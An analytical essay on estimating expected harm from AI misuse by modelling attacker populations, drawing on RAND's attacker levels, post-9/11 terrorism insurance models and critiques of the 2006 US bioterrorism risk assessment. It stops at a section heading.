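# Estimating expected harm from AI misuse by modelling who the attackers are

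## From what a model can do to how much harm to expect

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Estimating the expected harm requires knowledge of both the AI system and the people who might misuse it. Developers have focused mostly on the AI system. Before releasing a model, they run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do a dangerous task or help a person do it. Less work has gone into estimating how many potential attackers there are, how capable they are, and what they want. Terrorism risk analysts have struggled with these questions since the attacks of September 2001, but AI misuse researchers began studying them seriously only in 2025 and 2026.

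A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. The adversary population for a kind of harm is all the threat actors relevant to it, described by how their skill, resources and intent vary. Expected harm is the average harm per year, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The baseline is the harm, or an attacker's chance of success, without the AI system in question. Uplift is whatever the system adds to the baseline.

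### Why a test result is not a risk estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also describes translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons.

Testing a model's capabilities covers only part of an ordinary risk assessment. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) lists three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard. The score provides some of the information needed to estimate frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works, but it doesn't measure the consequences.

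Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, as a cautionary case. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, attributed a sudden drop that spring to the closure of a provider of free web domains. Writing the emails does not seem to have been what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may simply have been slow, and data from 2023 cannot show what attackers do with the far stronger models of 2026. Still, help with one step of an attack matters little if another step sets the limit.

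Biology offers a similar contrast. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% succeed unaided, 4.7 times the odds means about 34%.) But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and one of its size can miss a modest effect, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it does show that AI's measured effect on writing protocols can differ from its measured effect on laboratory work.

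A capability evaluation comes closer to showing how much harm to expect on its own when the model fails the tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical use of such evaluations at Google DeepMind. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which misuse could occur, and argues that a model below it needs no extra safeguards. If a model adds nothing to anybody's chance of success, the number of attackers hardly matters. But a model above the threshold might add a great deal of harm or almost none. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that the companies' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself.

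A test of a model's abilities also has to assume a particular attacker. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that evaluators should state beforehand which attacker a test represents. For example, if a model may try each hacking task several times, whether one success in five tries or one in a hundred should count as a pass depends on how much time and money the attacker has. The model's score may be quite different under the two rules.

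### The general calculation

Murray and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, build their models of misuse from four factors. Summed over types of actor, the calculation is:

Expected harm per year = Σ (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success)

In symbols this is E = Σ N·a·p·H, with one product for each type of actor. An analyst calculates E once for the baseline and once with the AI system available, and the difference is the harm the system adds. The formula is a more detailed version of the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula used in American homeland-security analysis. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), multiplies 10 actors by 200 attacks a year each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per successful attack to get about $102 million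 a year for one scenario.

Intent mostly affects the first two factors. N is the number of actors who would try at all, and a is how often they try, though resources also limit a because an attack takes time and money. Skill and resources together largely determine p. H depends on intent, skill and resources. Intent matters to H because a gang that wants a ransom will use the same opportunity differently from a group that wants mass deaths.

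AI can change every factor. Murray and colleagues separate N from a because AI may raise N by making attacks more tempting and a by making them quicker to carry out. AI can also raise p by supplying a missing skill, and H by, for example, helping an extortionist obtain a larger ransom. It affects the wish to do harm least directly, although Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, mentions radicalisation and recruitment as possible routes. He also points out that if AI laboratory assistants make a feat seem more achievable, more groups may attempt it, and one of them may succeed. This weakens the argument from inability, because a belief that the tool helps can raise N even where the tool does not raise p.

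All this depends on who can access the model. The release condition is how a developer makes the model available, whether as downloadable weights, to the public through a website, or only to vetted customers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes the release condition as a separate factor in a similar equation.

### An invented example

Suppose a population has only two types of attacker. The 10,000 unskilled attackers each make one attempt a year, with a 0.1% chance of success, and cause 1 unit of harm when they succeed. The 5 elite attackers have a 60% chance of success and cause 1,000 units of harm per success. Model A raises only the unskilled attackers' chance of success, to 1%, while Model B raises only the elite attackers' chance, to 70%.

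| Case | Baseline harm per year | With the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unskilled attackers | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Model B, each elite actor attacks every year | 3,000 | 3,500 | 500 |
| Model B, each elite actor attacks once in ten years | 300 | 350 | 50 |

Which model adds more expected harm depends on how often elite actors choose to attack. Model B is worse if each attacks every year, and Model A is worse if each attacks once a decade. The two are equal when 5 × a × 0.1 × 1,000 = 90, which gives a = 0.18 attempts per elite actor a year, or about one every five and a half years. Testing either model more carefully would not reveal the actual rate. An evaluator who reported only relative gains would call Model A much more dangerous, because it multiplies success by ten while Model B improves it by a sixth.

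The same holds for the unskilled. If only one in ten of the 10,000 would try, Model A adds 9 units and Model B is worse in both cases. If Model A instead leads another 10,000 people to try, it adds 190 units, and the elite would have to attack about once every two and a half years for Model B to match it.

### Spreading skills and raising the ceiling

Model A spreads an existing ability to more people. A different worry is that AI will let the most capable actors do what nobody could do before. Sandbrink drew this distinction early, in 2023, arguing that language models such as chatbots would give more people access to existing knowledge, while biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, would increase the maximum harm that sophisticated groups could cause. With both kinds of tool, more people could cause that greater harm.

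The distinction has held up better than its assignment to particular tools, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological software on a user's behalf. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than an internet-only group. But the review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, the two-group example leaves out the people who matter most, those in the middle who already have most of what an attack requires. CSIS compares this to a ladder on which each actor starts at a different height. AI adds some rungs,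 and whether the actor then reaches the harmful outcome depends on which rungs were already there.

In the formula, spreading skills raises N and p among less able actors. Extending what the most able actors can do raises H for them, and a change in H can outweigh changes in all the other terms. Suppose Model C leaves the elite's success rate at 60% but raises the harm of each success from 1,000 units to 10,000. It adds 27,000 units of expected harm a year if each elite actor attacks yearly, and 2,700 if each attacks once a decade. Model A would be worse only if each elite actor attacked less than once in 300 years. Intent decides which model is worse when the harms are of similar size, but when one model raises harm by much more, even a very rough estimate of intent is enough to rank them.

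### Correlated skill and intent, and what an average hides

Skill and intent may be correlated. People with long training have careers to lose, which may make them less willing to attack than people without the skill. States have also held back weapons they possessed. Sandbrink recalls that the United States left its biological weapons of the 1960s out of its war plans, partly for fear of harming friendly troops, and that Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted their effect and feared retaliation. But people who want to do harm have a reason to acquire the skill, and criminals who live by extortion get better with practice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect a new tool to do more damage if it appeals to an actor who is both extremely capable and intent on causing a lot of harm.

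Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives the wrong expected number of successes if abler actors try more or less often than weaker ones. For example, if two actors succeed in 10% and 50% of their attempts and make two attempts a year between them, the averages are one attempt each and a 30% chance of success, which gives 0.6 successes a year. The correct figure is 1.0 if the abler actor makes both attempts and 0.2 if the weaker one does. If a is an actor's number of attempts and p is their chance of success, the mean of a × p equals the product of the two means plus their covariance, which measures how far a and p rise and fall together. Dividing the population into finer types reduces the error, provided there is enough evidence to estimate a and p for each type.

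Expected harm has another limitation, which refining the attacker types would not remove: it is an average, so it doesn't show how much harm varies from year to year. In the example, when each elite actor attacks once a decade, their baseline harm averages 300 units a year, but it is zero in about 73 years out of 100, when none of them succeeds, and 1,000 or more in the rest. The unskilled attackers with Model A cause close to 100 units every year. An actor with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a million units of harm also averages 100, but few governments would treat the two threats alike. Ten years of records would almost certainly show no harm from that actor.

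Murray and colleagues aim to estimate the probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount ("X% probability of >$Y"). They use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain inputs. The spread in their results reflects experts' uncertainty about those inputs, not chance variation in damage from year to year, so averaging at an earlier step could still hide a rare catastrophe.

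### RAND's five levels of attacker

To use the formula, an analyst needs a list of attacker types. Work on cyberattacks usually uses a scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. RAND, an American research institute, drew up the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for the narrower purpose of working out what security an AI company needs against the theft of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

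| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
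| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale combines funding, skill, workforce, infrastructure and access into one number, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. It also grades operations rather than people, so a capable group making a low-priority attack counts as OC2. OC3 is broad because the scale was designed for security planning. It includes both a disgruntled employee and a ransomware gang because defending against them costs about the same. That grouping makes sense for a security planner but is poorly suited to estimating harm, since the two may differ greatly in number and aims.

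The definitions don't include the number of actors at each level or grade what attackers want. They mention frequency only for the top two levels. The leading cyber nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers a "handful" of operations. RAND did ask experts to score how feasible each method of attack was at each level, but the score combines the attacker's ability with their willingness to go ahead, and it applies to a single operation. Zhang uses six separate attributes (technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon), which would distinguish the employee from the gang, but none of them covers the number of actors or their motives. Murray and colleagues, who recommend OC1 to OC5 as a list of actors for cyber risk, therefore have to estimate the numbers of actors and attempts from historical rates, incident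 reports and expert judgement.

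## The insurers' terrorism models built after 9/11

Insurers have used models of terrorist attacks since 2002 because they need to price the risk. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion. Before the attacks, nobody had modelled how much insured value had built up in central Manhattan, according to Mitchell and Silke's *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (2023). In late 2002 Congress passed a law that provides federal money for the largest losses and requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. Insurers have received about $68.3 billion in premiums for this cover, according to a Treasury estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

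The most widely used model is the Probabilistic Terrorism Model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe-modelling company now owned by Moody's. Its main rivals are Touchstone, from the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, and Sunstone, owned by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

These companies already modelled hurricanes and earthquakes. Terrorism differs from these hazards because it involves human intelligence and intent, according to Major (2002) in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*. A terrorist is an intelligent adversary who observes the defences and chooses the best remaining option. Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the RMS model, accounted for this with three premises: attackers follow the path of least resistance, the authorities are more likely to discover larger plots, and the state limits terrorism through what Woo calls a "control process".

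### Targets, weapons and relative likelihood

RMS's model starts with a catalogue that pairs targets with kinds of attack. When the model launched in 2002, the catalogue covered about 1,500 American targets and 16 kinds of attack, Insurance Journal reported. The most detailed outside description comes from RAND, which used the model in 2007 to assess a passport rule for US land borders. (RMS was a sponsor of RAND's centre for terrorism risk.) By then the catalogue held more than 3,000 urban targets and 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to smallpox and a five-kiloton nuclear weapon. It included a place if an attack there could cause over $1 billion in economic losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or massive symbolic damage.

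Each pairing is a scenario, and RMS gives it a relative likelihood, which is the chance that a successful attack, if one happens, would be that one. RMS calculates this by combining weights for the city, the type of target and the weapon. It estimated an 89% chance that an attack would fall on one of the ten top-ranked cities. The weight for a weapon depends partly on its "logistics burden", a measure of the skill, labour, time and money an attack requires. Weapons with a heavy burden get a low weight, and the weights differ by several orders of magnitude.

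Skill and resources therefore enter the model as requirements of each attack. RMS does not model a population of attackers or estimate how many could meet those requirements, so if a skill became easier to acquire, someone would have to judge how far to lower the burden.

The models assume that terrorists choose the targets that offer the least resistance. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) illustrates this with American embassies. After the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States strengthened or moved its vulnerable embassies. Terrorists later scouted the relocated US mission in Istanbul, but in November 2003 they bombed the British consulate and a bank there instead. Protecting the US mission had moved the danger to other buildings, so an analyst who counted only the attacks prevented at the mission would have overstated the benefit.

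The principle of least resistance gives only an imprecise forecast of which targets attackers will choose, because they also care what a target is worth to them. RMS's 2007 ranking put government buildings in the first group of targets and railway stations in the third, although government buildings are usually better guarded. The experts' weights determine how much a target's value counts against the difficulty of attacking it. Later researchers have tried to derive this trade-off from game-theoretic models of attackers and defenders.

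### Plot size and discovery

The relative likelihoods sum to one, so they show only how attacks divide among scenarios. To get a yearly risk, RMS also needs the number of plots and the share that the authorities discover and stop before the attack (interdiction).

Woo argues that larger plots are more likely to be discovered because every member has family, friends and contacts through whom the plan can leak. If each member independently has a 25% chance of exposing the plot, a group of *n* people escapes notice with probability 0.75ⁿ. RMS's actual estimates, given in Woo (2013), *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, follow almost the same rule, with about a 26% chance per member.

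| Members | Chance of escaping notice, invented 25% example | Woo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 74% |
| 2 | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 6% | 5% |

In the invented example, a ten-person plot would have to do about 13 times the damage of a lone attacker to cause the same average harm per attempt. The table also shows a kind of uplift that a capability evaluation would miss. If software let one person do the work of five, the plot's chance of escaping notice would rise from 24% to 75%, even if the attack became no more likely to succeed.

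The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from about 2013, notes that the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon had only one family through which word could leak, so a pair of brothers is less likely to be detected than the formula implies. As corroboration, the paper cites Osama bin Laden's instruction that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten people. This shows that he shared the concern about large plots, but it does not support any particular rate. Woo (2016), in *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism*, discusses the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which three teams struck the same evening. The success of a large plot like this does not refute the rate either, because a plot with a 5% chance of escaping notice will sometimes escape it.

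### Terrorism as a control process

After a major terrorist attack, the state arrests suspects, recruits informants and strengthens likely targets, which makes another attack less likely. A hurricane prompts no response that makes the next one less likely. Woo therefore rejects the Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur independently at a steady rate, and considers three or more major attacks at separate times in one year extremely unlikely. RMS describes terrorism insurance as cover against the failure of counter-terrorism. Woo applies this reasoning only to countries with effective security services. In Pakistan, by Woo's account, most plots go ahead and the risk depends on the terrorists' own behaviour.

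RMS's published numbers show the effect of this suppression. According to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model*, RMS assumed 0.36 large attacks a year in the United States if there were two plots, 0.49 if there were three and 0.61 if there were four, so doubling the plots less than doubled the attacks. Assuming that each plot has a one-in-five chance of success, and that the first success halts all the others that year, comes close to these figures. The chance of an attack with *n* plots is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which gives 36%, 49% and 59%. This is a reconstruction, and RMS's own formula may differ.

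The response may not work quickly. RMS's white paper lists the attacks on London's transport system on 7 July and 21 July 2005 among the plots that the British authorities failed to stop. The second attack came at the height of the response to the first, and it failed because the bombs did not explode properly.

### Losses and the exceedance curve

RMS estimates the damage from each scenario with physical models. For a bomb, it calculates how the blast spreads and damages nearby buildings, given their height, age and construction. It then adds up property damage, business interruption and casualties. In RAND's run, the standard version of the model gave an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property losses a year. These figures exclude losses that the insurers in question do not normally cover, including government buildings, indirect economic damage, and casualties among shoppers,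 passengers and passers-by.

The models' main output for an insurer is an exceedance probability curve. For each amount of money, it gives the chance that a year's losses will reach or exceed that amount. A "100-year loss" of $100 million means a 1% chance each year of losing at least $100 million. An aggregate curve uses the total loss from all events in a year, while an occurrence curve uses only the loss from the largest single event.

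To see how the curve arises, suppose there is a 50% chance of one successful attack each year and no chance of a second.

| Attack | Chance per year | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb | 45% | $0.1 billion | $45 million |
| Large truck bomb | 4.9% | $2 billion | $98 million |
| Biological attack | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |

The average annual loss is $243 million. The curve has three steps, with a 50% chance of losing at least $0.1 billion, a 5% chance of at least $2 billion and a 0.1% chance of at least $100 billion. The 100-year loss is therefore $2 billion. If an expert doubles the estimated chance of a biological attack, the average rises by 41% but the 100-year loss stays the same. The average depends heavily on the scenario with the least evidence, while much of the curve depends on more common attacks. RMS's actual results are also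 very uneven. Its white paper gives a coefficient of variation of almost six, which would normally mean that the standard deviation of annual losses is almost six times the average.

### Setting and revising the frequency

Every result is proportional to the number of attacks a year. According to RAND, RMS set this number at twice-yearly conferences through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates. RMS also offered clients three threat outlooks (reduced, standard and increased) so they could see how much the results depended on the experts' interpretation of events.

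Some of the evidence behind the estimates was statistical. In *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, Ulrich (2006) told Congress on RMS's behalf that the company kept a catalogue of over 24,000 terrorist events, including about 1,000 "macro" attacks (car bombs or worse) since September 2001. For weapons that terrorists had never used, RMS relied on what Ulrich called "supposition", informed by expert opinion and sources such as a survey of jihadist websites. For nuclear attacks, Woo proposed an event tree, which splits the route to a weapon into branches, such as different sources of material and smuggling routes, and gives each a likelihood.

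Later RMS counted plots from court convictions and added the few that had evaded the authorities. Its white paper counts 30 major American plots that led to convictions in the decade after 9/11, or three a year. In 2012, after consulting a panel of experts and ten years of data on arrests and thwarted attacks, RMS lowered its standard estimate of planned macro attacks in the United States from four a year to three. Guy Carpenter reports that average annual loss fell by 19%. RMS changed nothing else, so the loss fell in the same proportion as the frequency.

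Revisions to the models have tended to follow recent events. RMS raised its estimate for 2005 after what Woo described as record numbers of macro attacks worldwide, according to Claims Journal (2004). AIR cut both the frequency and severity of attacks in its American model in 2011, as Claims Journal (2011) reported, and RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) announced cuts for large attacks in Canada and four European countries. Updating on experience is sensible, but a model revised this way will be slow to reflect a new kind of attacker.

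In RAND's study, the uncertainty made a tenfold difference to how effective the passport rule had to be to cover its cost of about $360 million a year. RAND halved and doubled the standard risk level and tried several ways of putting a money value on deaths and injuries, which gave average annual losses from $1 billion to $10 billion. The rule would have to reduce terrorism losses by 35% at the lowest figure and by 3.5% at the highest. RAND had no estimate of how much the rule would actually reduce them.

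### Three models of the same threat

Mitchell and Silke compared RMS with its two rivals using the vendors' technical documents, some of which were about a decade old. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, which owns Sunstone, but the two still call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary".

| | RMS | Sunstone | Touchstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 1.3 million | About 300,000 |
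| Area for probability estimates | Major cities in seven countries | Worldwide, with gaps | United States |
| Smallest bomb | 272 kg | Under 25 kg | 226 kg |
| Shooters and truck-ramming | No | Yes | No |
| Basis of attack frequencies | Past attacks, plots and expert judgement | Past attacks, adjusted by experts | Past attacks and a Delphi panel |

Touchstone comes closest to describing the attackers themselves. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in rounds, with feedback between rounds. The experts, who come from American security agencies, consider Islamist, state-sponsored and domestic groups separately. For each kind of group and weapon, they break a plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill and time each step requires and its chance of success. The result is the chance that an attack succeeds if the group chooses it.

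Sunstone relies more on history. An attack in the past five years counts as 0.65, one from five to ten years ago as 0.25, one from ten to 25 years ago as 0.08, and anything older as 0.02. In Mitchell and Silke's example, two small bombings of police stations in a region, one in 2018 and one in 1990, together score 0.67. Sunstone turns the scores into shares of the region's total, which reflects the number of attacks in the latest year. Experts may then adjust each figure by up to 20%. The 9/11 attacks, now more than 25 years old, would count for about one thirty-second as much as an attack last year. This weighting tracks changes in common attacks well but discards most of the evidence on rare ones.

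RMS and Touchstone left out small bombs because they rarely cause catastrophic property losses, and Mitchell and Silke think the models probably omit shootings and vehicle attacks for the same reason. These omissions suit an insurer of large buildings, but a government concerned with deaths would find them serious, because shootings and vehicle attacks have been common in Western countries in recent years. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) compares two bombings in Manchester. An IRA bomb in 1996 cost insurers £400 million but killed nobody. The backpack bomb at the Manchester Arena in 2017, which would have been too small for either model to include, killed 22 people besides the bomber.

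### The plots nobody counts

All three models depend on databases that mostly record attacks that went ahead. If one country has ten plots a year and its police stop 90% of them, while another has two plots and its police stop half, each suffers one attack a year and the two look the same in a database of attacks. But if the police in each country start to miss an extra tenth of all plots, attacks double in the first country and rise by only a fifth in the second. Sunstone's statistical input consists entirely of past attacks, so this difference can enter the model only through its experts' judgments. The same problem would arise for any AI misuse that police or companies usually stop before it does harm.

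In 2006, Ulrich asked Congress for the number of attempted or suspected attacks over five years that the intelligence services had not made public, with the stage each had reached and how sure the services were about it. Ulrich argued that totals would be enough, without operational details. Mitchell and Silke described the same gap in 2023, writing that modellers without security clearance in every country cannot know how many plots the authorities stopped.

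Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, used public records to estimate part of the gap. The number of plots in progress at any moment equals the rate at which plots begin multiplied by their average duration, so three new plots a year lasting eight months each would mean two under way. Kaplan sought to estimate these durations in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012). IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014) describes his use of court records from terrorism cases to estimate both the number of undetected plots and the chance of detecting them. Court records do not cover plots that their members abandoned or that the authorities disrupted without a prosecution, so part of the gap remains.

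### RMS's case that its frequency is right

Critics doubted the models from the start. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when AIR put Washington in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator, Lawrence Mirel, objected that such models rest on too little data about human behaviour. RMS answers in its white paper that its modelled frequency agrees closely with the record of the decade after 9/11. To make this comparison, RMS used a counterfactual analysis to estimate how many attacks might have succeeded given the plots that existed, taking account of the number of people in each plot, the chance of technical failure and the near misses. For illustration, 30 plots with a one-in-five chance of success each would give six expected attacks in ten years, or 0.6 a year, which is close to RMS's figure before the 2012 revision.

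The check is weaker than it sounds because RMS carried it out on its own product, in a paper that supported renewing the federal insurance programme, and the paper gives the conclusion without the calculation. The analysis and the model also both assume that discovery depends on the size of the plot. If that assumption is wrong, the two numbers could agree and both be wrong.

RMS names three major plotters whom the American authorities failed to stop between December 2001 and the Boston bombing of April 2013: Richard Reid, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab and Faisal Shahzad. All three bombs failed. Three attempts in just over 11 years is about 0.27 a year, roughly half the modelled rate, but three events are too few to show which rate is right. In 2020 RMS reported that no terrorist vehicle bomb had succeeded in Britain or the United States since 9/11. RMS credits counter-terrorism, but the record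 would be the same if there were fewer capable attackers than it assumed.

### A rebuilt model and a simpler alternative

In 2022 Moody's released a rebuilt version of the RMS model, which Mitchell and Silke's comparison does not cover. Winnan explains in *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* that it simulates more than two million events. The older model listed single attacks and allowed for coordinated ones mathematically, whereas the new one simulates coordinated attacks explicitly and includes a wider range of weapons. Winnan reports in *Intelligent Risk Platform delivers new benefits for terrorism modeling* that it now covers workers' injuries as well as property. Simulating more events gives a smoother curve but does not show how many people are plotting. Neither announcement includes a test against actual losses. Mitchell and Silke planned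 to run all three models on the same set of insured properties and compare the results with real losses, but they do not appear to have published such a comparison.

In November 2025 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the consultancy Blackthorn questioned the long-standing assumptions behind terrorism scenarios and pricing (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *Deterministic models key for reinsurers to secure better-informed terror strategies*). They favour deterministic models, which calculate the loss from a specified attack without estimating how likely anyone is to attempt it. Insurers already worked partly this way in 2006. Ulrich described companies that might cap their exposure at $500 million within any 400-metre radius, or refuse to risk losing more than $100 million to a two-ton bomb anywhere in the country. An insurer can enforce either limit without knowing how many terrorists there are,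 but it still needs to estimate how often attacks will happen to set a price.

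## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006 and its critics

A government planning its defences has a harder problem than an insurer setting a price, because its spending may change what attackers do. In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide American spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them.

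DHS also asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The review committee set out its objections in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The 2006 assessment is secret, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from this review and the department's reply.

### How the event tree worked

The method, probabilistic risk assessment, came from nuclear safety, where engineers use it to estimate the chance that a series of failures will end in an accident. It uses an event tree, like the one Woo proposed for nuclear attacks, with a probability on every branch. A scenario is one route through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the route.

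DHS's tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review. The first stage set how often terrorists would attempt an attack. The next stages covered which of eight kinds of target they selected, such as a large building, an outdoor space or the food supply, and which of the 28 agents. Later stages covered acquiring, producing, transporting and releasing the agent. Twelve of the stages represented the terrorists' actions, and the other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop them. Separate models estimated the deaths from each path through the tree.

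A much smaller, invented tree shows the arithmetic. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of selecting an outdoor target and a 10% chance of then selecting a particular agent. It has a 30% chance of acquiring the agent, a 50% chance of escaping discovery and a 20% chance of producing enough of it. The probability that the group completes the whole route is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0006. If such an attack would kill 20,000 people, the route contributes 12 expected deaths per plot.

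The same sum fits the formula that DHS used more widely:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. In the invented tree, the two choices give a threat of 0.02, the next three steps give a vulnerability of 0.03, and the consequence is 20,000 deaths.

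Experts, most of them from Battelle, supplied the probabilities. To reflect the experts' uncertainty, DHS gave each probability a range of possible values, drew from the ranges 500 times for each agent and recalculated the tree each time. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios. Once terrorists had selected an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and might kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario with that probability and 50,000 deaths adds 0.000005 expected deaths.

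Finally, DHS divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents, so that the average risks summed to one. An agent with a score of 0.2 accounted for a fifth of the estimated risk, but a reader could not tell from the score whether the total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

### The committee's objections

The committee mainly objected that DHS treated a terrorist's decision like the failure of a valve. It thought the analysis should produce the probability of each choice, rather than take it from experts at the start. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had believed, DHS's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would select it would stay the same. The experts' guesses about selection also mattered a great deal. Three agents together held about 80% of the selection probability, and the committee wanted DHS to print the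 selection probabilities beside the ranking so that readers could judge how much they had determined the order.

Five committee members, including the chair, Gregory Parnell, used 9/11 as an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using this method before the attacks would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. A low probability for one plot is not a mistake if the probabilities for all possible plots add up to the right total, so this is not quite fair to event trees. The stronger criticism is that al-Qaeda chose its target and weapon together, because the combination suited its aims.

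The committee also found the assessment far more detailed than the evidence could support. Its 17 stages allowed about a billion routes. DHS had asked experts for a range around each probability, although the average of the range is enough to calculate the overall distribution of deaths. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the result is the same as for 20%. DHS answered that the ranges showed officials how uncertain the ranking was, which is a good reason to collect them but doesn't make the guesses any better.

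Parnell and colleagues also objected to the detail in the contagion model, which follows people from susceptible through exposed and infected to recovered. They wrote that nobody had the data to support such a model for any agent on the list, "not even" anthrax. DHS (2008) replied in a technical review that the committee had examined the wrong model, one proposed for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used this kind of model only for six contagious agents. The anthrax example supports DHS, because anthrax was not one of the six.

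The clearest mathematical error was in the number of attacks to expect from a group that succeeds once and keeps going. If each further attack has a probability λ of evading the authorities, the expected total is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 attacks when λ is 0.9. DHS's equation gave 1.25, and its first correction gave 91. DHS accepted that the equation was wrong but said the error did not affect the published results, because it changed the overall frequency of attacks and DHS had reported only each agent's share of the risk. DHS disputed the committee's other statistical criticisms, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the secret report.

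That defence depended on the scaling, which the committee considered a serious fault in its own right. The committee imagined a cheap alarm for biological agents, about the size of a smoke detector, that cut deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. Such an alarm would not change any number in DHS's scaled ranking. A ranking by agent could also lead officials to overlook a cheap measure that worked against several mid-ranked agents. DHS replied that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risk and that it could remove the scaling at the "push of a button". But the department had not published the unscaled results even in the classified report, so officials could not use them to decide whether a measure was worth its cost.

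The committee concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

### Three ways to model a terrorist who chooses

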